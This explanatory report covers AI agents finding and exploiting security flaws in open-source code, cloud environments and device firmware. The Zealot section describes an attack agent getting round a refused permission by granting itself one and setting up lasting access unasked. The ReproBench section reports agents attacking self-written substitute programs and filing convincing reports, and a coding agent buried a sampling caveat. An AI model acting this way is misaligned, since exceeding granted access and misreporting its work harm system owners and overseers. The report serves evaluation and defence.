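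On 5 November curl's maintainers received an email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic's analysis rated one medium and 44 low. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that three were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

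The precision was therefore 11% if a finding has to be a vulnerability, and 91% if it only has to be a real bug. The second figure is close to the 90.6% in Anthropic's May results. This doesn't prove that the outside firms counted ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities, because they looked mainly at findings rated severe, while curl received mainly minor ones. Curl had also recently raised its standard for calling a bug a low-severity vulnerability. To interpret a precision of about 90%, a reader needs to know who judged the findings and what they counted as correct.

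Stenberg, who leads the curl project, concluded that the reports were of high quality but much too long, and that they labeled far too many findings as vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of them, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. A month before reaching this conclusion, in *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) had refused to call AI-assisted reports slop because they were typically accurate.

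Stenberg also pointed out that AI tends to find problems no user has run into. People usually report a bug because curl did something they did not expect, while many of the 45 findings were theoretical. He suggested curl might reconsider taking part if future findings were equally trivial.

Another test of a vulnerability's practical importance is whether attackers have used it. By November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 442 CVEs that it could attribute to Anthropic, and had found evidence of attackers using two. This gives some reason to doubt that every serious-sounding finding would have led to an attack. But it is poor evidence that the flaws were harmless, because some attacks go unnoticed and Anthropic was looking for flaws so that developers could fix them before attackers used them.

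### What Mozilla, Cloudflare and other partners found

The organisations that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing searched their own software, so they could judge the findings with knowledge that outside reviewers lack. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, which Anthropic says is more than ten times as many as Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A fix is better evidence than a candidate or even an outside firm's verdict, because the people responsible for the code decided the problem was worth fixing. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite human researchers, though the model did not find any new kinds of vulnerability.

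Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems by May, including 400 of high or critical severity. Anthropic describes these findings only as bugs, so some may not have been vulnerabilities. Cloudflare's staff thought the model had a lower rate of false alarms than human testers, but Anthropic's account gives no percentage. The 7,245 findings left for Cloudflare's engineers by June are a separate count.

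The totals have since grown much larger. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic said in October that Glasswing partners had verified at least 129,000 vulnerabilities from April to July, and that its own open-source searches had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The data came from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

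That estimate again depends on whether the partners in the survey resemble the rest, and those with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer. The partners also decided for themselves what counted as a verified vulnerability. If some used a standard as loose as that of Anthropic's scanner and others one as strict as curl's, the total combines findings that met very different standards. The 129,000 figure is good evidence that companies found many flaws in their own software, but it can't be compared directly with the 6,009 findings that outside firms confirmed.

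### Measuring recall with planted and known flaws

None of these results measures recall. One way to measure it is to plant flaws, as DARPA did for its AI Cyber Challenge. In the 2025 final, the seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, a recall of 86%, and patched 43. No single system found as many. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, but the contest could not measure recall for flaws of this kind because the programs may have contained many more.

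Another way is to use flaws that developers have already fixed, as Anthropic did in its test with 21 logic bugs. CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, uses 1,507 such flaws from 188 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and must produce an input that crashes the faulty program. The attempt succeeds only if the same input does not crash the corrected version, because a crash in both versions probably means the model triggered a different bug.

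NYU's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* reports that the Berkeley researchers' agents discovered 17 new bugs in these projects in 2025, 15 of them zero-days, and that they found about 2% of all flaws. By April 2026 Anthropic was reporting a CyberGym score of 83.1% for Mythos Preview. Progress has been fast, but the two percentages may not describe the same task. Mythos Preview was given descriptions of the flaws, and searching a program without a description is much harder. A high CyberGym score therefore shows that a model can reproduce flaws it has been told about, but doesn't estimate the share it would find without that help.

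CyberGym has also become so easy that it no longer separates the best models. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, so it treats 95% as the highest possible score, though it suspects the real limit is lower. The instructions don't say clearly that the model must use the flaw in the description, and leading models can crash the program in some way in more than 95% of the tasks.

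A model tested on old flaws may also reproduce answers from its training data. Carlini and colleagues gave this as a reason for turning to zero-days, which nobody had discovered before. But a search for unknown flaws has no list of correct answers, so its recall, the share of existing flaws it finds, is unknown.

### Whether Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws or at exploiting them

In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, assessing discovery and exploitation separately. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because certain tests used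 an early version of Mythos Preview that was considerably weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

Anthropic's own tests also showed a sharp improvement in exploitation. When Carlini and colleagues gave the models flaws from an older version of Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

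Epoch AI was much less certain about discovery. It found that the number of high and critical CVEs from 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. The organisations may have found more flaws because they searched much harder, and an older model might have found many of the same ones for the same money. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small models that anyone can download recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples. (Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large project, so this is weaker evidence than it first appears.)

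Epoch AI's other main example was curl, which several AI tools had already examined. Mythos Preview's first search of curl produced one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms, and Stenberg saw no evidence that the model did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI inferred from this that those tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found. It concluded that the model's advantage in discovery was probably fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity, both of which save reviewers a lot of time.

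In November, OSS Scanner found another five vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs in curl, so the project still had flaws for AI to find. This makes the curl example look weaker. However, the scanner may have used a newer model and a different harness, so its results don't show that Mythos Preview could have found these flaws in the spring.

Some evidence also comes from tests that gave different models the same number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview caused 595. In a related test that Epoch AI mentions, Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases, compared with 61.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 80% for the later Mythos 5. In the experiment with 45 agents, which Anthropic published two months after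 Epoch AI's review, the group using Mythos Preview found more than six times as many vulnerabilities as the group using Opus 4.8.

These results suggest that Mythos Preview was a real improvement in discovery as well. However, they all come from Anthropic, and a crash is not necessarily a vulnerability. They also don't answer Epoch AI's question of how much more the model finds for the same money. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, had made a video about the model that some critics considered alarmist. When he took up the broader question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he answered that he was "50/50".

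## How weaknesses in cloud environments differ from flaws in code

Organisations rent cloud environments from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Programs running there can have the same flaws as programs anywhere else, but many cloud weaknesses are misconfigurations, which an agent that reads only a program's source code will usually miss.

### Machines, identities and permissions

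Suppose the company that sells the door program moves to the cloud. It runs its website on rented virtual machines, which are shares of the cloud provider's physical computers. It keeps its customers' badge records in a bucket, a named container for files. Staff can start a machine or copy a bucket by sending the provider a request over the internet.

Before fulfilling a request, the cloud provider checks who sent it and whether that sender, which may be a person or a program, has permission. Programs have their own identities, often called service accounts, so a website can fetch files without using an employee's password. A person or program can also take on a role, which is a set of permissions for a particular job.

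The customer chooses most of these permissions. If the company accidentally lets everyone read the badge records, the provider's software is still working correctly, so the provider has nothing to patch.

### How harmless settings can combine

The company's settings might contain this path:

**internet → test website → website's service account → maintenance role → badge records**

The test website is open to the internet so that staff can try it from home, and it holds no real data. Its service account can take on the maintenance role because the site once had to restart machines after updates. The maintenance role can read every bucket because it makes the nightly backups. The badge records themselves are closed to the public.

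Each setting had a sensible reason, and few people would worry about any one of them. But someone who takes control of the test website, perhaps through a flaw in its code, can use this chain of permissions to reach the badge records. The company can block the path by removing any one link. The easiest to remove is probably the website's access to the maintenance role, which the website no longer needs.

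*Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) gives a similar example. A developer should have access only to development storage, but an unintended link between roles also gives her access to production storage, which the live business uses. The example has 250 users, 45 roles and 180 storage buckets, so checking by hand who can read what would mean considering 45,000 pairs of users and buckets, and every chain of roles that might connect each pair.

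The provider doesn't keep a finished list of who can access what either. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that access depends on the permissions attached to the identity, those attached to the bucket, and any conditions on them. A broad permission can also include a narrower one without naming it, so an administrator who is allowed to do anything can read the badge records even if no setting mentions the two together. Checking only the bucket's own settings can therefore give the wrong answer.

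### Why a live system is harder to examine

Anyone can download an open-source project and search the same copy for a month. A cloud environment keeps changing during the search, as staff add machines, install new software and grant permissions. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) studied thousands of organisations and found that 60% were running software components released less than 24 hours earlier. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) argues that such systems are now too large and change too quickly for manual testing to keep up.

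A cloud environment also belongs to someone, so outsiders can examine only the parts that face the internet, and may break the law if they test those without permission. Insiders can see only what their credentials, such as passwords and access keys, allow. Two agents running on the same model can therefore reach different conclusions if one can read more of the settings.

Testing is riskier too. OpenAnt can crash its sealed-off copy of a program repeatedly without harm, but a careless test of a live system could delete the badge records or lock people out of their offices. One way to reduce this risk is to test on a replica. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system by Yang and colleagues that tries out repairs on a replica, then applies only the successful steps to the real environment. The replica has to match the original closely, including its permissions, or a repair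 that worked in the test may still cause trouble.

Settings are easier to check than code. An agent can query the provider to find out whether a bucket is public, whereas it may need to build a test to confirm a suspected flaw in a program. Deciding whether the setting is a mistake is harder. A public bucket is fine if it holds a website's pictures but a serious problem if it holds badge records. *JAF* (2026), a paper on agents that assess misconfigurations, notes that telling a necessary setting from an accidental one takes knowledge of both the software and its surroundings.

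### From scanners to defensive agents

Many owners already use configuration scanners, which compare settings with a list of rules and report every violation. Each rule normally sets the severity of its findings in advance. Goldberg and Engelberg (2026), in *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, examined 99,073 findings from 599 rules and saw that each rule gave the same severity whatever it was applied to. They also cite a study of more than 1,000 storage buckets in which over 80% of default warnings about public access were false alarms.

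A defensive agent can investigate the same warnings, using read-only access to settings that the owner gives it. In Goldberg and Engelberg's system, the agent first suggests how an attacker might exploit the weakness. It then checks the affected resource, whatever connects to it, and other security products' reports. It raises, lowers or keeps the severity and records its evidence.

In one case, a scanner rated a service with an exploitable vulnerability as high severity. The agent found that the service was switched off, received no traffic and was not scheduled to start. It lowered the rating only to medium, because someone could still switch the service back on. In another environment, where the vulnerable software was running, the agent raised the rating for the same scanner rule to critical.

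The agent can lower a rating only if it has observed at least one fact that reduces the danger. To raise a rating, it needs evidence that the danger is worse than usual and must check that no other protection blocks an attack. An empty search result doesn't count as evidence of safety, because the relevant data may never have been collected.

Goldberg and Engelberg work for Sola Security, which developed the system. They tested it on 9,967 findings that two commercial scanners had rated high in eight production environments. The agent lowered 58.5% of the ratings, raised 16.6% and left 24.9% unchanged. The most common reasons for lowering a rating were that the resource was not attached to anything or not reachable from the internet. For 62 of the 138 rules they studied more closely, the agent raised the ratings of some findings and lowered others, so better-written rules would not have solved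 the problem.

The researchers then took the findings from one of the two scanners and checked the agent's main evidence directly with the cloud provider. The evidence was correct in 99.4% of the cases they could decide, and would have been correct in 81.8% of all cases if every undecided one had been wrong. This check covered the facts but not the ratings. An agent could be right that a machine has no connection to the internet and still underestimate the danger from an intruder who is already inside. The study had no record of later attacks to compare the new ratings with.

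It also included only findings that began with a high rating, so it can't show whether the agent would detect several low-rated settings that together form a path, as in the badge example. Other companies offer similar agents, but Goldberg and Engelberg found no reproducible published test of whether those agents' revised ratings are correct.

### What agents miss in a large environment

Goldberg and colleagues tested a more open-ended kind of search by asking three systems 28 questions about a live AWS environment, such as which roles could read its buckets. Two of the systems were general coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which had read-only access and the standard AWS command-line tool. The third was Sola Security's own product, which searches a prebuilt map of resources and permissions.

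Nobody had a complete list of correct answers, so the researchers used a language model to combine the claims from all three systems, check them, and give more weight to those with serious consequences. Each system's score is its share of this combined total. The last column covers four questions about how far an intruder could get from a given starting point.

| System | Model | Overall score | Score on how far an intruder could get |
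|---|---|---|---|
| Sola Security's product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 27.8% |
| Codex | GPT-6 Astra | 28.1% | 28.8% |

These scores are not true recall, because a weakness that all three systems missed does not count against any of them.

The coding agents' most worrying mistake was drawing conclusions about the whole environment from a small part of it. When asked which roles could read the buckets, Claude Code sampled 40 of roughly 5,000 buckets and said that no bucket had access rules of its own. But 65 had rules that allowed anyone to read them, although other settings may have blocked that access. Even a random sample of 40 would have missed all 65 about 59% of the time. Claude Code disclosed the sample size, but in a note below the answer, where a hurried reader could miss it.

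Sola Security designed both the test and the winning product, and the coding agents had no special security tools, so the gap might be smaller in a fairer contest. Claude Code also beat the product on three questions. Still, a prepared map would plausibly help, much like OpenAnt's list of functions. In *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena*, a benchmark of 257 attack and bug-finding challenges from the cloud security company Wiz, the same model's results also varied dramatically with the software around it.

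Incomplete searches are a bigger problem for defenders than for attackers, because a defender has to find every open storage bucket to avoid leaving data exposed, while an attacker may need only one.

### The Zealot experiment

In April 2026 Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, published an experiment in which AI agents attacked a cloud environment. The researchers built an isolated environment on Google Cloud and planted weaknesses in it. They placed their system, Zealot, on a virtual machine inside the environment and told it to copy sensitive data out of a database service, without telling it how.

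Zealot consists of a supervising agent and three specialists, one each for networks, web applications and cloud permissions. The supervisor decides which specialist acts next and tells it only what it needs for that task. The specialists report important discoveries back, and only the supervisor has an overview of the whole operation. Unit 42 had found that agents without central control were hard to manage and repeated or undid one another's work.

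The attack had four phases:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The network specialist explored the surroundings and found another machine running a web application.
2. **Initial access.** The web specialist found a flaw in the application and used it to obtain the credentials of a service account.
3. **Exploring the cloud.** The cloud specialist used these credentials to see what data and permissions were available. It chose a set of data labelled as production, but the service account was not allowed to read it.
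4. **Gaining permissions and taking data.** The specialist found a way round the refusal, which included giving itself an extra permission, and copied the data out.

The agents went from initial access to copying the data in two to three minutes, according to *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*, daily.dev's summary of a report by the news site Dark Reading. That time doesn't include reconnaissance, when Unit 42's main example of wasted effort occurred. The network specialist agent often spent a lot of time examining an address that a person could see at once was irrelevant. Several times, the agents got stuck in a loop and a person had to intervene.

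In another case, Zealot set up lasting access to a machine without being asked. Unit 42 called this a sign of "emergent intelligence". A simpler explanation is that keeping access is a standard step in human attacks, and the model's training data probably included many descriptions of it.

Unit 42 concluded that AI is a "force multiplier" that speeds up the exploitation of familiar misconfigurations but does not necessarily create new ways to attack. Zealot used only known techniques. Choosing and combining them used to require a specialist, but the experiment shows that agents can do it with little help.

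### Whether Zealot would succeed in a real company

Zealot had advantages that a real attacker might not have. It started on a machine inside the environment, so it didn't have to break in from the internet, and the researchers had made sure that a path to the data existed. Heath Renfrow of the security firm Fenix24, quoted in SC Media's *AI-driven cloud attacks reach ‘functional’ maturity, says Unit 42*, similarly objected that Zealot had used known techniques against a "pre-weakened environment". Unit 42's account doesn't include the number of runs or the success rate.

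Unit 42 replies, in effect, that most cloud environments already have weaknesses like the planted ones. Datadog's data makes this fairly believable. About 30% of the AWS user accounts with active access keys had keys more than three years old, and anyone who steals such a key can normally use it from anywhere. Only 55% of organisations on AWS, up from 40% a year earlier, had a data perimeter, a set of rules that also requires requests to come from a trusted account or network. But these figures count single weaknesses among Datadog's customers, so they don't show how many organisations have a complete path from an exposed machine to sensitive data.

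Evidence from past break-ins is also mixed. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) examined a sample of intrusions into its customers' environments in the second half of 2025. Misconfigurations gave attackers their first access in 21% of cases, down from 29.4% in the first half of the year, while flaws in customers' software accounted for 44.5%. Yet permissions may matter more once an attacker is inside. In incidents reviewed by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2026), every attacker who got beyond the edge of a cloud environment had misused valid accounts and credentials. Zealot's attack followed the same pattern, first exploiting a software flaw and then misusing a service account.

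The size of a real environment would probably slow the agents down. Zealot wasted time on irrelevant addresses even in an environment built for the experiment, and a large company has far more of them. Real data may also lack a label such as "production". But a large company also has more settings that could form the single attack path an attacker needs.

Monitoring could make the biggest difference. Unit 42 doesn't describe any defenders trying to stop Zealot, but lists eight alerts that Palo Alto Networks' products raise in response to its behaviour. Six concern steps before any data leaves, such as an unusual search through permissions, so a company with these alerts would have had a chance to block the service account in time. But if the later phases took only two or three minutes, a person would probably have been too slow, and the company would have needed software that acts on alerts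 automatically. Unit 42 also warns that many detection systems are designed around human attackers' behaviour and may not reliably recognise agents. Palo Alto Networks sells detection products, so independent tests of both claims would be useful.

Benchmarks can leave out the risk of detection. Wiz's benchmark gives agents three attempts at each challenge, sets no time limit and counts the best result. In a monitored environment, a failed first attempt could alert the defenders and prevent a second.

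Real intrusions since April support some of Unit 42's concern, though not the figure of two to three minutes. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker whose agents breached a company's network within hours, and Datadog mentions agents that combined ordinary cloud weaknesses in intrusions lasting several days. Agents can also leave distinct traces, as those in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) did. An attack that lasts hours or days gives defenders more time to notice such traces than Zealot would have allowed.

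## Why device firmware is harder to search and harder to repair

The company that makes the door program also sells the badge readers beside the doors. Each reader contains a small computer that runs its own firmware. An agent can download an open-source project, and the owner of a cloud environment can let an agent read its settings, but an agent searching a badge reader's firmware may have only the device itself to examine.

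### Missing source code and missing hardware

Device makers rarely publish their source code. If they release the firmware at all, they usually release it as an image, a file of machine code that the device's processor can run but people can hardly read. The image lacks most of the names and comments that help a model guess what a developer intended. Some makers also encrypt the image.

A researcher who has unpacked an image still has to run it. Many devices use processors whose instructions an ordinary PC can't carry out, so researchers use an emulator, a program that imitates another kind of computer. But the firmware also needs the device's own chips and stored settings, and often stops when they are missing. A badge reader's program might wait forever for a signal from an antenna that the emulator doesn't imitate.

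Testing on the real device avoids this problem but can destroy the device. *IoTBec* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that crashed a TOTOLINK router so badly that even the reset button didn't restore it.

An agent's conclusions about firmware are hard to trust without a test. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026), researchers gave agents the firmware of small devices. One agent found blank encryption keys for a Bluetooth connection and reported a vulnerability. The agent recognised its mistake from the way the device behaved, but only after a person pressed it to validate the finding.

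### Starting with only a CVE number

*ReproBench* (He, Wu et al., 2026) measured where agents get stuck. The agents received only the CVE number for each of 30 known vulnerabilities in routers, cameras and similar devices. They had to find the right firmware, unpack it, locate the faulty program, get it running and trigger the flaw. Most other tests, including CyberGym, skip the early steps by giving the agent a prepared target. Five models tried each vulnerability three times, for 450 runs in total.

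Only 8 of the 150 combinations of model and vulnerability (5.3%) succeeded. The agents averaged 13.9 points out of 15 for gathering facts about a flaw, but only 3.7 out of 20 for getting the program to run outside its device.

When that step proved difficult, the agents often wrote their own program with a similar flaw and attacked that instead. This happened in 45.3% of runs. Their reports could look convincing and include real crashes, so a hurried reviewer might accept them as confirmed findings. Other agents gave up too early. For one Xiaomi flaw, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the firmware was unavailable. In the only run where it checked, it was able to download the firmware.

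Missing login checks were especially hard to locate because an agent can search machine code for a risky operation by name, but not for a check that nobody wrote. The forgotten expiry date in the door program would be hard to find for the same reason.

The five models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Newer models would probably do better, but general ability may not be the main factor. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, achieved five of the eight successes, which He and colleagues attribute largely to its persistence in looking for firmware and its better fallback plans.

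Models can also help with the hardest step, getting firmware to run in an emulator. *FirmCure* (2026) describes a system that uses a model to do this. The system failed to make two images fully usable within 45 minutes, one of them from Xiaomi's AX9000 router. Yet 6 of the 16 successful runs in ReproBench involved that router. The computer used by He and colleagues happened to have the same type of processor as the router, so the agents could run the faulty program without an emulator. How hard a device is to test therefore depends partly on the researcher's equipment.

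### Combining fuzzing with a model

*FirmAgent* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make up for the weaknesses of two older methods, static analysis and fuzzing. Static analysis often misjudges where outside data enters a program, which causes false alarms. In six firmware samples, only about 22% of the functions that a leading tool treated as inputs accepted outside data. Fuzzing reached about 90% of the real inputs but only 25% of the dangerous operations further on, because the programs' own checks and settings blocked it.

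FirmAgent therefore uses fuzzing to find the inputs and a model to follow the data from there. A second agent writes a test for each suspected flaw. The model also corrects the output of the decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into approximate source code. In one example, the decompiler had lost the link between a user's input and the command that uses it, which hid the danger.

The researchers tested FirmAgent on 14 firmware samples from seven makers, mostly for routers, and ran four earlier tools on the same samples.

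| Tool | Main method | Findings reported | Real vulnerabilities | Precision | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmTaint | Static analysis | 27 | 10 | 37% | 3 minutes |
| HermeScan | Static analysis | 215 | 71 | 33% | 8 minutes |
| Greenhouse | Fuzzing | 20 | 8 | 40% | 24 hours |
| Hy-FirmFuzz | Fuzzing and program analysis | 13 | 13 | 100% | 78 minutes |
| FirmAgent | Fuzzing and a model | 200 | 182 | 91% | 1 hour |

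Of the 182 real vulnerabilities, 140 were previously unknown. Only 17 had CVE numbers when the paper appeared, but the evidence for the others is fairly strong because the researchers ran the agent's tests on real devices. The tests worked unchanged for 167 flaws and after small adjustments for the other 15. All 18 false alarms were about buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. The model had often misjudged the sizes involved.

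Ji and colleagues also tested the system without the model. They kept the inputs that fuzzing had found but used HermeScan's method of tracking data. Compared with HermeScan alone, these better starting points cut false alarms from 144 to 49, but the number of real vulnerabilities stayed at 71. The model accounted for most of the extra vulnerabilities that the full system found.

However, Ji and colleagues chose samples that would run in an emulator, so their test left out the obstacle that stopped most agents in ReproBench. Their emulator often fails with newer firmware, so the 91% precision may not apply to newer devices. The emulator also runs only one service at a time, so FirmAgent can miss flaws that involve several programs.

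### Searching without the firmware

IoTBec needs neither the firmware nor the source code. It relies on manufacturers reusing code, which means a flaw in one router often exists in related models. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a flaw in the parental controls of one Tenda router is present in at least 18 Tenda devices.

After a person logs in to a device, IoTBec explores the device's settings pages and compares them with those of related products that have known vulnerabilities. If it finds a match, a model uses the published description of the known vulnerability to write tests for the new device. The model also varies the tests in case a neighbouring setting has the same vulnerability.

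IoTBec detected 183 vulnerabilities in 21 related devices from five makers, using a reference collection built from 261 CVE entries for six products. Of the 183, 169 had CVE numbers. Of these, 53 were new discoveries, with an average severity of 8.6, and the other 116 were already in the catalogue. IoTBec is therefore at least as useful for checking whether a device has a known vulnerability as for discovering new ones.

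Model-guided fuzzing found 25 vulnerabilities that were not in the reference collection. They appear to be included in the 183. Yang and colleagues call all 25 previously unknown in their summary, but elsewhere they say they confirmed only four as missing from earlier CVE entries for the same products.

All of IoTBec's findings were real, so its precision was 100%. Its reported recall of 93% is less informative because the researchers measured it against the combined findings of IoTBec and two older fuzzers, which had found only 13 and 26 vulnerabilities.

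The choice of devices also helped IoTBec, because the reference products had many published flaws and the test devices came from the same series. Of the 183 vulnerabilities, 136 were in Tenda products. IoTBec is unreliable when the reference and test devices come from different makers, and it would find little in a device if related products had no published vulnerabilities.

After losing the TOTOLINK router, the team ran its tests in an emulator, which required the firmware. Someone without the firmware would have to test on a physical device and risk breaking it.

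### Firmware written in several languages

Many newer devices run firmware written in several programming languages. A script in Lua or Python may receive a request and pass it to a program in machine code. Most static analysis tools for firmware handle only one language and stop tracking the data when it passes to code in another.

*PANGOLIN* (Jia, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to follow requests across these boundaries and then guide a fuzzer. The model also helps find hidden interfaces, which are functions that can be called over the network but don't appear on the device's settings pages. In 12 physical devices from eight makers, including Cisco and Xiaomi, PANGOLIN found 2,856 interfaces, of which 1,793 were hidden.

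PANGOLIN discovered 68 previously unknown vulnerabilities. The makers confirmed all of them, and 31 had received identifiers by publication. An earlier tool, LABRADOR, found 23 vulnerabilities in the same devices. The 45 it missed were all in hidden interfaces, so PANGOLIN's advantage came from finding and analyzing functions that LABRADOR never tested.

The total may count some flaws more than once. Three GL.iNet routers had six vulnerabilities each, but only one router's six received identifiers, so the three products may share the same six flaws. Any double counting matters less to owners, since each product needs its own update.

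PANGOLIN found the same number of vulnerabilities with each of three models, including small ones such as GPT-4.1 nano. The harness seems to have mattered more than the model for this task. PANGOLIN is weak at detecting buffer overflows because one small program can crash while the rest of the device keeps running normally. After repeated restarts, some devices would not reconnect until someone restored their factory settings, which makes a fully automatic search difficult.

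Forescout, a security company, ran into a similar language problem in OpenNDS, an open-source program that runs the login pages of many public Wi-Fi networks. Forescout's researchers used AI agents to find four new vulnerabilities, including one that the company's experts had missed in an earlier review. One set of agents started from the results of conventional scanners, which could not follow data between the program's two languages. Those agents missed a flaw that a single agent had found without the scanners.

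### A high success rate on practice targets

*VEXAIoT* (Swinea, Aryal and colleagues, July 2026) reported that its agents succeeded in 95% of 260 attacks on device software. That is far above the 5.3% in ReproBench, but the targets were very different. *VEXAIoT* used virtual machines that had been deliberately made vulnerable for training and research. The software was already running, most of the weaknesses were well known, and the experiment included no physical devices.

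Of the 13 failures, 7 happened because the model refused to help. The result suggests that agents can reliably exploit familiar weaknesses once a vulnerable system is running and they can reach it. That is a concern for old devices with known flaws, but the result doesn't show that agents can find new flaws in unfamiliar firmware.

### One mistake in billions of devices

An agent can also find a flaw in a device without examining the firmware. Device makers build much of their software from open-source libraries, which an agent can search and test on an ordinary computer. Claude Mythos Preview found one such flaw, CVE-2026-5194, in the wolfSSL library.

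When a device receives a certificate, it calculates a short fingerprint of the contents and checks the signature against it. A longer fingerprint makes forgery harder. Like the door program, wolfSSL lacked a necessary check, and it accepted fingerprints that were too short. OSV's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, gives the flaw a critical severity score of 9.3.

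The library's developers acted quickly. According to GCVE (2026), another database, the CVE number dates from 30 March 2026, and the public entry, with a link to the fix, followed on 9 April. But Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now* estimates that about 5 billion devices and apps use wolfSSL. The missing check did not necessarily put all of them at risk, since the danger depends on the version and on how each product checks certificates.

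The same reuse can help defenders, because one search of a library benefits every product that contains it. Agents can also start from the product. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, they first identified the open-source projects that a firmware image probably contained, which could show where known flaws might be.

### Why a fix may never reach the device

The owner of a badge reader normally can't replace wolfSSL inside it. The manufacturer has to build new firmware with the corrected library, test it on each model and release it, and then the owner has to install it. If the manufacturer has never said which libraries it uses, the owner may not know the reader needs an update.

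BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices* advises owners to ask their vendor for firmware with the corrected version of wolfSSL, but warns that older or unsupported devices may never get it.

Older research suggests that device makers are often slow to patch third-party code. Yang and colleagues cite AutoFirm, which found outdated third-party libraries in 67.3% of more than 6,000 firmware images and an average patch delay of up to 1.34 years. They also cite FirmSec, which found 128,757 vulnerabilities from third-party components in more than 34,000 images, or nearly four per image.

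These figures probably overstate the immediate danger, because a device may not use the faulty part of a library. But they describe firmware images, and many owners have not installed the latest version, so the devices in homes and offices may be further behind.

Once a maker ends support, repairs never reach the device, even if the hardware works for many more years. Sometimes a firmware component no longer has a maintainer. Yang and colleagues mention Microsoft's warning about Boa, a discontinued web server that is still present in many devices. To repair a new flaw in Boa, a maker would have to write the fix itself or replace Boa entirely.

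Updates can also introduce risks. Swinea and colleagues note that some devices don't check whether an update is genuine, so an attacker could use the update system to install altered firmware.

Publishing a flaw in an unsupported device can help attackers, including state-linked groups interested in routers, while the owner has no patch to install. The owner can replace the device, or keep it off the internet and watch for unusual activity. Disconnecting a badge reader may be inconvenient, but a router is of little use offline, so its owner will usually have to replace it.

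## What separates bug hunting from attack

Suppose an employee of the badge reader's manufacturer and someone planning a burglary each set an AI agent to work on the reader's firmware. Both agents unpack the firmware, look for places where outside data comes in, and test for flaws they suspect. Someone who saw only this technical work couldn't tell which agent was working for the burglar, even after seeing an agent find the missing expiry check.

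Defensive systems such as OpenAnt and Cloudflare's harness imitate attackers and test what they find, so a careful bug hunter often ends up with something close to an exploit. People usually distinguish bug hunting from attack by asking whether the owner gave permission, whether the search stayed within its agreed scope, what the searcher intended, and what happened to the finding. Each question helps in ordinary cases but is unreliable in some harder ones.

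### A reporter finds a flaw in six hours

*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) shows how little hunting for vulnerabilities now requires. Otto, a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop, had no coding experience and used his own laptop and two free AI models.

One of the models helped him choose a target. He wanted software that people relied on but that thousands of specialists hadn't already examined, and settled on add-ons, called plugins, for the website software WordPress. He installed WPIDE, a plugin that runs on more than 40,000 sites. He then followed the models' directions through its code, though he didn't know many of the terms, and found a flaw that could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes.

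Finding the flaw, testing it and writing the report took six hours. Otto sent the report to Patchstack, a company that handles reports of WordPress flaws, and received confirmation 24 hours later. The flaw now has a CVE number.

One success doesn't show how often beginners succeed, and Otto had picked a promising place to look, since plugins account for more than 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities. But he is probably right that many other people are discovering they can do this, and that some of them mean harm. Someone who meant harm could have done everything Otto did before he sent the report.

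### Permission

Before a penetration test, the owner signs a contract that names the systems the testers may attack, the dates and usually the methods. Without this permission, much of the same work would be a crime.

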